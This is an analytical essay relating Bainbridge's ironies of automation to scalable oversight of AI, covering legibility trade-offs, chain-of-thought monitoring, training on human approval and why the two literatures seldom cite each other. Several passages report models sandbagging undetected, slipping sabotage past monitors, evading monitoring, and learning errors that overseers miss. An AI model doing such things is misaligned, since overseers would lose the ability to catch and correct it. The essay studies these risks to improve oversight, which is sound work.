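People's weakness at reviewing code is a good reason to use AI reviewers, but it isn't evidence that AI reviewers catch what people miss. Their usefulness depends largely on whether they make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the code. Two copies of a model may misread a requirement in the same way, so the second approves the first one's error. Several participants in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the agent to check its own work, but general requests gave them little protection. An independently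 trained reviewer with specific instructions might do much better, but the experiment did not test one.

A company could have AI review all its code and ask experts to examine a random sample in depth. The sample would show how often the AI reviewers fail, and it would cost much less than having experts read everything. But this would work only while the company still had people who could find faults that the AI missed. Those people would read less code each year, so the company would have to pay them to keep practising code review even though AI did most of it.

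## How closely the earlier work matches scalable oversight

Bainbridge's plant operator and a person rating an AI system's answers both have to judge a machine that may be better at the task than they are. The table compares their situations and covers oversight of AI both in training and at run time.

| | Bainbridge's automated plant | Scalable oversight | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why judging is hard | The computer is faster, and the company may have installed it because human judgement was inadequate | The model may outperform the overseer at the task | Close |
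| Making the machine easier to follow | The computer uses the operator's methods and pace, at some cost in efficiency | Developers keep the model's reasoning readable, at some cost in accuracy or computing | Close |
| Checking the checker | Operators may not notice that an alarm has failed | People may not notice that an AI monitor has failed | Fairly close |
| Help that backfires | Checking the computer adds to the operator's work | Persuasive AI explanations lead judges into error | Weak |
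| Source of the machine's behaviour | Engineers' rules | Training, often on people's approval | None |
| Hidden errors | A side effect of good control | Sometimes a result of learning what people approve | Weak |
| Who knows what good work looks like | People who once did it by hand | For some tasks, perhaps nobody | Partial |
| Stopping the machine | Often possible | Often possible, but a fault learned in training remains | Partial |

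### The impossible task and the weaker judge

Bainbridge's operator has to accept or reject the computer's decisions using the same judgement that the company found inadequate. Someone choosing between two plans for securing a computer network is in the same position if the model that wrote them understands network security better than she does. Bainbridge asked which decisions such a person should accept but did not answer the question. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are attempts to answer it.

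Faas and colleagues restate the irony for current AI. Organisations use only systems that are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors very hard for an overseer to detect.

The match is not exact, because Bainbridge was discussing decisions that engineers could fully specify. Given enough time, someone could have confirmed from the computer's records that it had followed its rules. Nobody can write complete rules for a good summary or a sound safety assessment, which is one reason developers train models on human judgements. Even with a week to assess such an answer, a rater has no such rules to check it against.

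Bainbridge's conclusion is also narrower than the phrase "impossible task" suggests. She ended by saying that the remaining difficulty is time pressure, since people can solve problems impressively when they have time. This fits the problem Amodei and colleagues posed in 2016, in which a competent judge is short of time. It fits less well with the problem Christiano and colleagues posed in 2018, in which the judge may never be able to follow the work. Her remark about inadequate judgement does apply to the later problem, but she did not develop it.

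### The cost of readable reasoning

Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods the person can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured a similar trade-off in language models.

Researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems it often got wrong.

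The researchers then tried a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, played two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect ones that convinced it. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

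By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than the original model. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60 percent and the correctness-only model's at 80 percent.

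The method also needed a verifier of the right size. It worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover. With a ten-thousandth, the game became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that a verifier can be too limited to check the work at all. If so, there may be a limit to what developers can achieve by making a very capable system explain itself to a much weaker judge.

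Kim and Lee avoided this loss of accuracy by dividing the job between two models. One solved the problem, and the other rewrote the solution so that a small verifier could check it, keeping the same answer. Accuracy was 57.0 percent before the rewriting and 56.9 percent after it. A single prover, trained much as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs, reached 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

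A translation also wouldn't serve Bainbridge's aim of letting an operator who disagreed with the computer trace its decision back to the point of disagreement. It is an argument for the answer, which the first model may have reached in another way.

When a model acts by itself, how it reached its decision matters a great deal, so developers monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, for signs that it is about to do something it shouldn't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as a new and fragile opportunity, and leaves open how monitorable a model has to be before developers can rely on it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring how well a person could read the reasoning. This gives a lower bound on monitorability, because more capable monitors may be able to use text that people can't.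 A fall in the measure could serve as an early warning.

OpenAI's reports on its own models became less encouraging during 2026. When it introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, it tested whether the model could control its reasoning when told to, such as by avoiding a particular word. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the model succeeded in only 0.3 percent of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. OpenAI considered this a good sign, because a model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble disguising it.

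OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a later system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

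Developers also face Bainbridge's choice between efficiency and readability when they design a model. Part of Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes data through the same block of the network several times without producing any text for people to read in between. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on Astra's design, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. In its safety statement, OpenAI does not name the design as a cause of the decline in monitorability.

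Bainbridge's problem was easier in one respect. A computer programmed to use the operator's methods did use them, whereas an AI model's written reasoning can be clear and still not reflect how it reached its decision. Outsiders also may not see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) documents that some companies give customers only a summary of it or leave it out by default.

### Alarms, monitors and aids

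Bainbridge recommended alarms because people are bad at noticing rare faults, then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. The same question now applies to AI, because OpenAI has added automatic monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes cases OpenAI disclosed in which monitoring was off or its alerts reached no one.

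An AI monitor can also judge badly while it is running. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats AI overseers as Broadbent treated people on watch, distinguishing between their ability to tell good work from bad and the threshold at which they accept it. Showing them a record of the procedure behind a recommendation moved that threshold, even though the quality of the answers was the same. A temperature alarm doesn't have this weakness, because it goes off at the same temperature however an operator presents the reading.

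Bainbridge's warning about computer aids bears a mostly superficial resemblance to recent findings on misleading AI help, because the people involved made opposite mistakes. The operators in the study she cited duplicated the computer's work, while the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment who saw an AI's full reasoning relied on it too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar result for dermatologists, whose accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Skitka's research on automation bias is a much better precedent for overreliance on AI than anything in Bainbridge's paper.

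Assistance doesn't always make human review worse. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases in which the defendant had not responded worked faster and more accurately with an AI assistant. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. The paper suggests looking for other tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one. Scalable oversight has to deal with tasks in which verifying may not be faster, and debate is partly an attempt to make it faster.

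### Training on approval

When developers train a model on an overseer's approval, her mistakes affect which errors the model makes, whereas a plant operator who misses a fault doesn't make that fault more common.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 80 correct answers out of 100, along with 15 wrong answers that the overseer would catch and 5 that she would miss. If training removes only the answers she rejects, 85 remain, and accuracy rises from 80 to 94 percent. But the overseer used to catch three-quarters of the errors and now catches none, because only those she misses are left, so the model appears to her to have stopped making mistakes.

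The model can also become less accurate if some errors win more approval than correct answers do. Let p be the share of answers of a given kind at the start and a the probability that the overseer approves them. If each round of training reproduces answers in proportion to their approval, then after k rounds their share is proportional to

p × aᵏ.

Suppose the overseer approves 80 percent of correct answers, because some are hard to follow, and 90 percent of smoothly written wrong answers. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate, a model that starts with 80 correct answers for every 5 such errors will produce more errors than correct answers after 24 rounds. Real training is more complicated, but it also tends to favour whatever earns more approval.

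Kirchner and colleagues produced an extreme case by rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent against verifiers that had not yet been through enough rounds of the game. Wen and colleagues tested whether the flawed reward was the reason people were misled in their experiment. They trained models on actual correctness instead, and the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. For questions about stories, the explanations were often too unconvincing for evaluators to decide whether the answer was right.

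Developers who know the correct answers can therefore avoid rewarding persuasive errors, though the resulting work may be hard for people to check. When nobody can establish the correct answer, developers have to rely on a judge, with whatever weaknesses that judge has.

Bainbridge described automation that hides faults, such as a controller that compensates for a leak by opening the inlet valve wider, so that operators don't notice the leak until it is too late to correct. But the leak doesn't adapt to monitoring, so watching the valve will expose it next time too. Training a model on an overseer's approval favours errors that get past that overseer's checks. If the overseer adds a new check and developers keep training on the overseer's verdicts, the model may learn to make errors that the new check also misses.

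### Lost experts and the off switch

In the plants Bainbridge described, people had usually controlled the process by hand before computers took over. Someone therefore knew what good control looked like, and the company could train others if it was willing to pay. Similarly, people know how to do much of the work they now give to AI, including most programming, and can teach others to do it. This is less true of the tasks for which AI safety researchers devised their methods, such as setting economic policy with advice that no one person can follow.

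Bainbridge also recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap. Stopping an AI agent is often easier than stopping a chemical plant. But a company will stop the agent only if someone notices a problem, and a fault learned in training will remain when it restarts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that flaws in the research behind a model are expensive to correct once they have affected its training, because the company has to retrain it, and that the flaws may not be detectable.

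### An overseer whose ability changes

Most experiments on scalable oversight measure how well people can oversee an AI system once or over a short period. Their results may be misleading because, as human factors research shows, the job changes the person doing it. Someone who spends a year approving an AI system's work may become a better or worse judge of it.

The Elo formula that Engels and colleagues used can be used to estimate how much lack of practice could matter. An overseer rated 400 points below the system wins about 9 percent of games. If lack of practice lowered the overseer's rating by another 100 points, the overseer would win about 5 percent, even with no improvement in the system. Nobody has measured how much a person's rating would fall after a year of approving AI work.

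Errors also tend to be more frequent in short experiments than they would be in a good system. In the study by Bowman and colleagues, the chatbot was wrong on about a third of the questions, and participants saw the correct answer each time, so they had constant reminders to be careful. A person supervising a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases gets few reminders and may never learn about the errors they miss. Vigilance research suggests that this person will do worse, even with the same knowledge.

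Overseers can also improve. The raters in the study by Jain and colleagues became more accurate with practice, after which the AI's help stopped being useful. Other changes don't last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to the recommendations of a risk assessment tool, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A shorter experiment would have missed the later change in both cases.

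To find out what happens over time, researchers could follow the same overseers for several months, test them periodically without AI, and reduce the share of errors to a realistic level. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies did part of this by comparing doctors' unaided work before and after they had used AI.

### When tired approvals become training data

If overseers get worse and their approvals become training data, the two problems may reinforce each other. Approvals given at run time can enter training even if the overseer only wanted to finish a task.

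Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person whose approval the system needs before it can act from one who can intervene but does not have to. They call the first a gate and the second a switch, and place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They also include reviews after a decision, which come too late to change it but may lead to retraining. A developer who wants to learn from these people's responses will find the switch harder to interpret, because a person who did nothing may have checked the decision and agreed with it, or may not have looked.

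Mitchell and colleagues describe how the cycle could work:

1. An overseer gets tired of approving requests and starts accepting any plan that reads well.
2. The developer treats these approvals as evidence of success and trains the system on them.
3. The system learns to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. The overseer examines this output even less closely, and the next set of approvals is worse.

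They present this as a potential loop and cite no case in which anyone has observed all of it, but there is evidence for parts of it. Decades of experiments show that people check automation less when it seems to be working and they have other things to do. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and evaluate agents by how users respond, though this doesn't show that any company has trained a model on tired people's approvals. Wen and colleagues found that training can make output more convincing without making it more correct, but their evaluators were short of time, not worn out by months of approving requests. No one has tested whether the resulting output makes overseers more careless, or whether the effect grows over repeated rounds of training.

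Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for a system whose style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue, but such a correlation could have other causes. A stronger test would train two copies of a model, one on approvals from rested overseers and one on approvals from tired ones, then give the output of both to fresh judges.

The loop would matter less if developers replaced users' approvals with feedback from other AI systems, which Mitchell and colleagues say is increasingly common. AI judges don't get tired, but they have their own biases, and using them would remove whatever correction people still provide.

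Human factors research mainly explains why an overseer's attention declines, while AI safety research explains how training on the resulting approvals affects the model. A researcher who knew only one field could easily miss that these two effects form a loop.

### Is the match only hindsight?

A reader who looks for scalable oversight in a 1983 paper will probably find something that resembles it. Bainbridge's passage on the impossible task takes up about 200 words of a five-page paper, most of which is about displays, training and workload. The passage may seem important only because of what happened later.

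Some well-informed readers of Bainbridge's paper have passed over its lesson that a person may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, recommend the paper to designers of AI and draw four lessons from it and from aviation: people monitor badly, struggle to take over, lose their skills and trust automation too readily. Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the irony also describes an operator whose skills and awareness decline.

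This is a good objection to the claim that human factors researchers in general had recognised scalable oversight by 1983, but a weaker one to the claim that Bainbridge had recognised part of it. She introduced the passage as "a more serious irony" than the problem of staying attentive. She later proposed slowing the computer to a pace the operator could follow, which responds to the same difficulty. She evidently thought it was a real problem for designers, though she spent more time on others.

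The material on training and workload is also more relevant to AI than the objection assumes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. If that is right, many overseers now have the problems that Bainbridge spent most of her paper on.

### Applying the four tests

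Bainbridge's argument has the same structure as scalable oversight, because her operator must judge work he can't fully check. Most of the later experiments on monitoring lack this structure, because their participants could have recognised the errors by looking at the right instrument.

Only some of the causes of poor oversight are the same in AI as in automated plants. Boredom, lost practice and lack of time affect people who approve an AI agent's actions much as they affect plant operators, so remedies from control rooms are worth trying for them too. The same causes can also affect people who rate answers for training, but training makes the errors these raters miss more common, a cause that is absent from Bainbridge's paper. Rest and practice might help raters catch more errors, but would not stop training from favouring the ones they still miss.

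Bainbridge wrote about process plants, but her argument is also more general. The conditions she identified as making supervision difficult include rare failures and a computer that the company installed because human judgement was not good enough. AI systems can share both. The assumption that engineers can fully specify the computer's decisions does not carry over to AI, which makes the overseer's position worse.

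Only some of the claims in her paper became the subject of a research programme. Psychologists spent decades testing what she and her contemporaries had written about attention, takeover and skill, and airlines tried many of the remedies. The impossible task of checking a machine that knows more than its overseer prompted very little comparable work in the human factors research described here. AI safety researchers later developed sandwiching, debate and amplification for this problem, and began testing how well such overseers could do.

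## Why the two literatures seldom cite each other

Bainbridge's paper was already widely cited when AI safety researchers posed the problem of scalable oversight in June 2016, so if researchers in the new field overlooked it, obscurity was not the reason. Their reference lists should show whether they did.

### Four reference lists

The table covers four papers on scalable oversight and six human factors researchers: Lisanne Bainbridge, Raja Parasuraman, Mica Endsley, Thomas Sheridan, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka.

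| Paper | How many of the six it cites | Nearest thing to human factors in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 0 | Mathematical checks of aircraft collision-avoidance software |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | 0 | Studies of people making decisions with AI |
| Jain and colleagues, 2025 | 1 (Parasuraman) | Parasuraman and Riley on misuse and disuse |
| Bowkis and colleagues, 2026 | 0 | A medical review of automation bias |

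The three lists without any of the six have 170, 31 and 35 entries. None of the four papers cites Bainbridge.

This is a small sample, too small to show that such citations are rare in the field. Suppose half of all papers on scalable oversight cited at least one of the six. The chance that four papers picked at random would include no more than one of them is

(1/2)⁴ + 4 × (1/2)⁴ = 5/16,

or about 31 percent. These four are not a random sample, either, and they are not independent. Geoffrey Irving is an author of the 2026 paper, and the authors of the other three thank him in their acknowledgements. People in such a small community probably learn what to read from each other.

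Counting names also misses ideas that reach a paper through later sources. In their 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues warn that people reviewing large amounts of AI research in a hurry will miss more mistakes, citing a 2012 review of automation bias by Kate Goddard and colleagues in a medical informatics journal. Mosier and Skitka did much of the early work on automation bias, but the 2026 paper does not name them.

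Bowman and colleagues cite five works on how people make decisions with AI, including a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. They report that Bansal's team found that simple explanations tend to make people trust an AI system more than they should, and that people and AI did worse together when the system showed its answer before the person had tried the problem. Both findings would have been familiar to anyone who had followed the research on automation bias, but Bowman and colleagues reached them through human-computer interaction, a newer field that studies how people use computers.

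### Aviation without the pilots

The 2016 paper is the most interesting of the four because Amodei and colleagues described the neighbouring fields they had considered, and human factors is not among them. They discussed engineers who verify systems that act on the physical world, "futurists" concerned with superintelligence, and earlier calls for safety research. They also listed related work on privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy.

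"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes close to human factors research several times. It praises the engineers who mathematically verified the US aircraft collision-avoidance system, but does not consider how pilots cope with that software. It expects machine learning to control industrial processes, the setting Bainbridge wrote about. It also cites a 1988 survey in *Automatica* on detecting changes in signals, and that journal had published Bainbridge's paper five years earlier.

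They also considered what a system should do when it recognises that a situation is unlike anything in its training. It could ask a person, but in an emergency there may be no time, so they suggested research on having the system fall back on cautious behaviour instead. Bainbridge had drawn much the same conclusion about very fast failures. The later researchers reached it independently, so citing her would not have changed this advice. It might have added a point about slower emergencies, in which there is time to ask a person but the person needs several minutes to understand what is happening.

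In 2025, Engels and colleagues noted that US regulators set numerical limits on risk, such as less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core, and they wanted similar numbers for the failure of AI oversight. Such limits are easier to carry over to a new technology than findings about flight crews, because someone using those findings first has to decide which features of a cockpit matter.

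### Human factors researchers on artificial general intelligence

From 2020, a few human factors researchers wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Paul Salmon, Tony Carden and Peter Hancock (2020) argued that their discipline had an important role in designing AGI but had hardly examined it. They based their analysis on Prometheus, an AGI imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that all fifteen categories of human factors method they considered could help in designing such a system, though some would need extending.

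*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) then reviewed research on the dangers and found only sixteen eligible articles. The risks they covered included an AGI escaping its owners' control, having unsafe goals and threatening human existence. The reviewers complained that there was little peer-reviewed work and that researchers had no standard terms.

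*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023) collected the views of ten researchers, who broadly agreed that AGI might threaten human existence but saw little evidence that human factors was influencing its developers. They proposed working with developers, publishing human factors research in other disciplines, and using human factors methods at every stage of an AGI system's life.

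These researchers mainly took two things from AI safety writing, its account of the danger and Tegmark's scenario. They proposed ways to design and manage a whole AGI system. They did not address how a person could supply a reliable training signal for a more capable system, which is the problem that led to debate and amplification.

The split within AI safety may help explain this. In their 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues distinguished their experiments on existing machine learning from the more philosophical work on superintelligence. Human factors researchers who started from Prometheus were reading the philosophical kind. The two kinds of work have since come closer together, and Tegmark himself co-wrote the study by Engels and colleagues.

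### Different journals and different words

Human factors researchers publish mostly in journals, while AI safety researchers often publish elsewhere. Of the 35 works that Bowkis and colleagues cite, 16 are blog posts, forum posts, essays or podcasts, and another 11 are preprints. Three are AI companies' reports on their own models, and one is a research memorandum. Only four are journal articles, all about human error or the reliability of science.

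A human factors researcher who searches for peer-reviewed articles could therefore miss most of the discussion, which would help explain why the 2021 review found so few. But this doesn't explain why AI safety researchers missed human factors research, since its journals are indexed and its best-known papers are widely cited. AI safety researchers also read more than recent preprints, as Amodei and colleagues cited statistics papers as old as 1923.

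Differences in vocabulary probably matter more, because a search for one field's terms may not find work that uses the other's. Jain and colleagues proposed giving the AI rater's uncertain cases to people, which they called hybridization, and traced related ideas under the names "selective prediction", "learning to defer", "algorithmic triage" and "delegation". Human factors researchers have argued about how to divide work between people and machines for seventy years, since the Fitts list, but they usually call it the allocation of functions, so a search for all the machine learning names could still miss their work.

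A researcher could test this explanation by giving AI safety researchers a search tool that matches meaning instead of words. If they then found and used human factors studies, that would mean vocabulary had been an important obstacle. If they found the studies but dismissed them as irrelevant, something else would have to be the cause.

### Different machines and different dangers

AI safety researchers often had no human overseer to study when they first proposed their methods. In the amplification experiments, a hand-written program took the person's place, and in the games run by Engels and colleagues, language models played both sides. These researchers therefore had little reason to cite studies of bored or distracted people.

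If this explanation is right, researchers should cite more work on human supervisors when people take part in their experiments. The four lists fit this. Bowman et al. and Jain et al. both tested people, and both cite several studies of how people work with AI. The other two papers present arguments and research proposals and cite much less such work. With so few papers, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

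The two fields also focus on different dangers. Human factors researchers usually study accidents in which a person could have prevented the harm by noticing something in time. Many AI safety researchers worry about systems that will be more capable than their overseers and may deceive them. Someone preparing for such a system could reasonably think they have little to learn from studies of tired pilots.

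Some AI safety researchers concerned about future systems have still read human factors work. Jain and colleagues, for example, considered AI systems that outperform experts or deliberately sabotage the rating process, and they cited Parasuraman and Riley. If concern about future systems explains much of the neglect, papers about present-day errors should cite human factors research more often than papers about superintelligence, even when both include experiments on people.

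### Little shared training

Few psychologists or machine learning researchers learn both how to train a language model and how to run experiments on attention. Irving and Askell recognised in 2019 that machine learning researchers often lack this experimental training, and called for social scientists to study the judges in debate. The gap between the fields persisted in several later papers in the sample. A machine learning researcher who looks for a social scientist may also find one who has never read the research on cockpit automation.

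Jain and colleagues wrote that their kind of oversight "is fundamentally an HCI problem" and that machine learning researchers were only beginning to engage with HCI. Their reference list is also the only one of the four to include any of the six researchers. It includes Parasuraman and Riley's paper and John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 paper on trust in automation, both from the journal *Human Factors*.

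This fits the training explanation about as well as it fits the others, because Jain and colleagues studied people, used a present-day problem and had learned the vocabulary of HCI. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare papers that differ in only one of them. For example, they could compare experiments on human judges in AI debates that had an author trained in psychology with those that did not. They would also need to check whether the psychologists joined before the literature search, because a team might have recruited a psychologist because it already wanted to use human factors research.

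### Citing what one can use

The most convincing explanation is that researchers cite another field when they can use its work. Amodei and colleagues wanted methods for a model that describes only part of how its data behave. They cited econometrics papers going back to the 1940s because econometricians had developed most of these methods. Bowman and colleagues found that their participants were sometimes confident and wrong, and cited a 1980 psychology paper on training people to judge their own accuracy. Both groups were willing to read outside their field and to cite old work.

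In 2016, human factors could offer little to someone designing a training algorithm around an accurate but expensive human judge. It became more useful once researchers had real people use an AI assistant. The lack of human participants and researchers' lack of shared training both belong in this explanation, because researchers have to know roughly what a field contains before they can judge whether it is useful.

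Leaving out a citation isn't always a mistake. A paper on an algorithm that learns from occasional accurate ratings needs evidence that the algorithm learns, and Mackworth's clock experiments don't provide any. The omission matters more when a paper relies on an assumption about people that human factors researchers have already tested.

### What earlier contact might have saved

The experiment by Jain and colleagues gives some idea of what researchers miss when they overlook the older work. They told raters that the AI assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, and displayed another warning beside its output. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. The students in Skitka's experiment had also followed wrong directives despite a warning. The newer experiment had no group without warnings, so the warnings may have reduced overreliance somewhat.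 But anyone who knew the older result would not have expected them to be enough.

Jain and colleagues also tried paying people to be accurate. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80 percent right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. On the sentences the AI was unsure about, unaided raters were right 67.3 percent of the time without the offer and 68.9 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Raters with AI help did no better when they could earn the bonus.

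The researchers had reason to try a bonus, since an HCI study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had found that higher pay reduced reliance on wrong AI advice. The human factors evidence on accountability was mixed, because accountability helped students but not professional pilots. Knowing this might have made the researchers less hopeful about the bonus, but they could not have predicted the result from it. On this evidence, the separation between the two literatures meant that AI safety researchers missed some useful warnings and a few better first guesses, but not a finished solution.

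### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described a more serious consequence in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). He argued that two published findings can together imply something that nobody knows, because nobody has read both. His best-known example concerned fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, in which poor circulation makes the fingers cold and painful. One group of researchers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another that people with Raynaud's often have unusually viscous blood. Swanson combined these findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with the syndrome.

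In 2026, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a loop in which approvals by tired reviewers become training data. This idea, too, comes half from human factors research and half from AI safety research, so anyone who had read both literatures could have suggested it earlier.

Swanson's idea fits the rest of the case less well. Bainbridge's impossible task and scalable oversight describe much the same difficulty, so they are not two halves of an argument. Someone who compared them in 2018 would have learned that the problem was older than it seemed, but would not have found a solution in either.

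There may be other links of the kind Swanson had in mind. For example, Amodei and colleagues asked how a system should learn when people can thoroughly check its work only occasionally. Moray and Inagaki asked how often a person should look at a machine, given how often it fails and how much effort a check takes. Combining the two could produce a method for deciding when to ask for a check, based on what the system would learn and how much damage an unnoticed error would do. The human factors model would have to change first, because it assumes that a person who looks can see the fault.

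### The contact of 2026

Mitchell and colleagues (2026) and Bodkin and colleagues (2026) both cite Bainbridge in work on overseeing AI. Both write about people who approve or review what AI agents produce, a job much like that of the operators Bainbridge described.

Endsley had already applied the ironies to AI in 2023, and Sellen and Horvitz had recommended Bainbridge's paper to AI designers the same year. These writers started from people's experience with automation and extended it to AI, whereas Bodkin and colleagues started from AI companies' research and the risk that nobody there would understand it, a starting point much closer to the concerns behind scalable oversight.

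The timing is some evidence that the machines mattered, because researchers began to cite Bainbridge in this kind of work after companies had started giving long tasks to agents. If the main obstacle had been training or vocabulary, it would have had no obvious reason to weaken just then, although the general growth of AI research would also produce more citations of everything. Citation is also uneven. Bowkis and colleagues, writing in the same year about whether people can judge automated safety research, cited none of the six.

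Researchers could partly settle this by collecting every paper on AI oversight since 2016, recording whether it concerns agents, training or both, and comparing how often each kind cites human factors research. If papers on agents began citing Bainbridge while papers on training still did not, the similarity of the work would explain the change better than a general growth of interest would.

### Would human factors researchers have posed the problem themselves?

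The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science, and that a discovery with only one discoverer needs explaining. On this view, a problem becomes visible once enough knowledge has built up around it, and if one person does not find it, another will.

Norbert Wiener in 1960, Bainbridge in 1983 and AI safety researchers from 2016 on each described at least part of the problem of overseeing automated systems. Amodei and colleagues cited neither Wiener's article nor Bainbridge's paper, which suggests but doesn't prove that they identified the problem independently.

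Human factors researchers have also tended to study whatever machines people were using at the time. They studied radar operators, and later pilots who depended on cockpit computers. Endsley, Gaube and Faas have all worked on the oversight of AI. The discipline would probably have studied people who supervise language models even if no AI safety researcher had ever mentioned them.

But Merton's argument is difficult to test. He pointed out that scientists often abandon work when someone else publishes first, so a discovery with one known discoverer may have had others on the way. That lets the theory explain almost any case. The theory also gives no estimate of how long the next discoverer would take, and an answer to a safety problem may be of little use if it comes ten years late.

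The strongest evidence on the other side is that human factors researchers did little with Bainbridge's impossible task for a long time after 1983, even though they could have studied it without modern AI. By the late 1990s, for instance, an experimenter could have asked amateur chess players to supervise a program that played better than they did, and had grandmasters mark their decisions. Cotra proposed essentially the same experiment for language models in 2021.

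The gap may reflect what organisations needed more than a lack of insight. Airlines and plant owners needed to know why competent operators missed faults that they could recognise once they looked. Few organisations had to supervise a machine whose work their own experts could not judge. Language models created that need, so human factors researchers might have turned to that problem in the 2020s because organisations needed answers, as they had with cockpits.

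Even then, human factors researchers would probably have posed only part of the problem. They usually ask how a person can work with a machine that engineers have already built, so they had little reason to study how an overseer's approval shapes a machine in training. The papers on AGI, for example, still concentrated on designing and managing the system as a whole, although AI safety writing was available to draw on. Three papers that share an author can't show what a whole discipline would have done, but they give no sign that it was close to inventing debate.

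The methods would have been even harder for human factors researchers to develop. Irving, Christiano and Amodei based debate partly on computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Some results in that field show that a weak judge can reach correct answers by questioning much more powerful provers. A psychologist might have thought of asking two experts to argue in front of a judge, as courts do, but would have had less reason to expect the method to work for questions far beyond the judge's ability.

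Machine learning researchers with no particular interest in safety are the more likely alternative source. Statisticians had worked on unreliable judges for decades. The 2016 reference list includes a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for estimating how often each observer makes mistakes, even when nobody knows the right answers. Any company that trained models on human ratings would have found that good ratings are expensive, and later that its raters were approving work they did not understand. It would then have had a commercial reason to look for a better method.

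Such a company would have discovered the problem when customers noticed its products failing. AI safety researchers described it in 2018, when raters could still check almost everything language models could do. That gave them several years to propose methods and find some of the weaknesses before people started relying on AI for work they could no longer follow. Human factors researchers could have used those years to study how people would behave when overseeing such work, but Irving and Askell, the only group to ask for their kind of help, addressed their 2019 appeal to social scientists in general.
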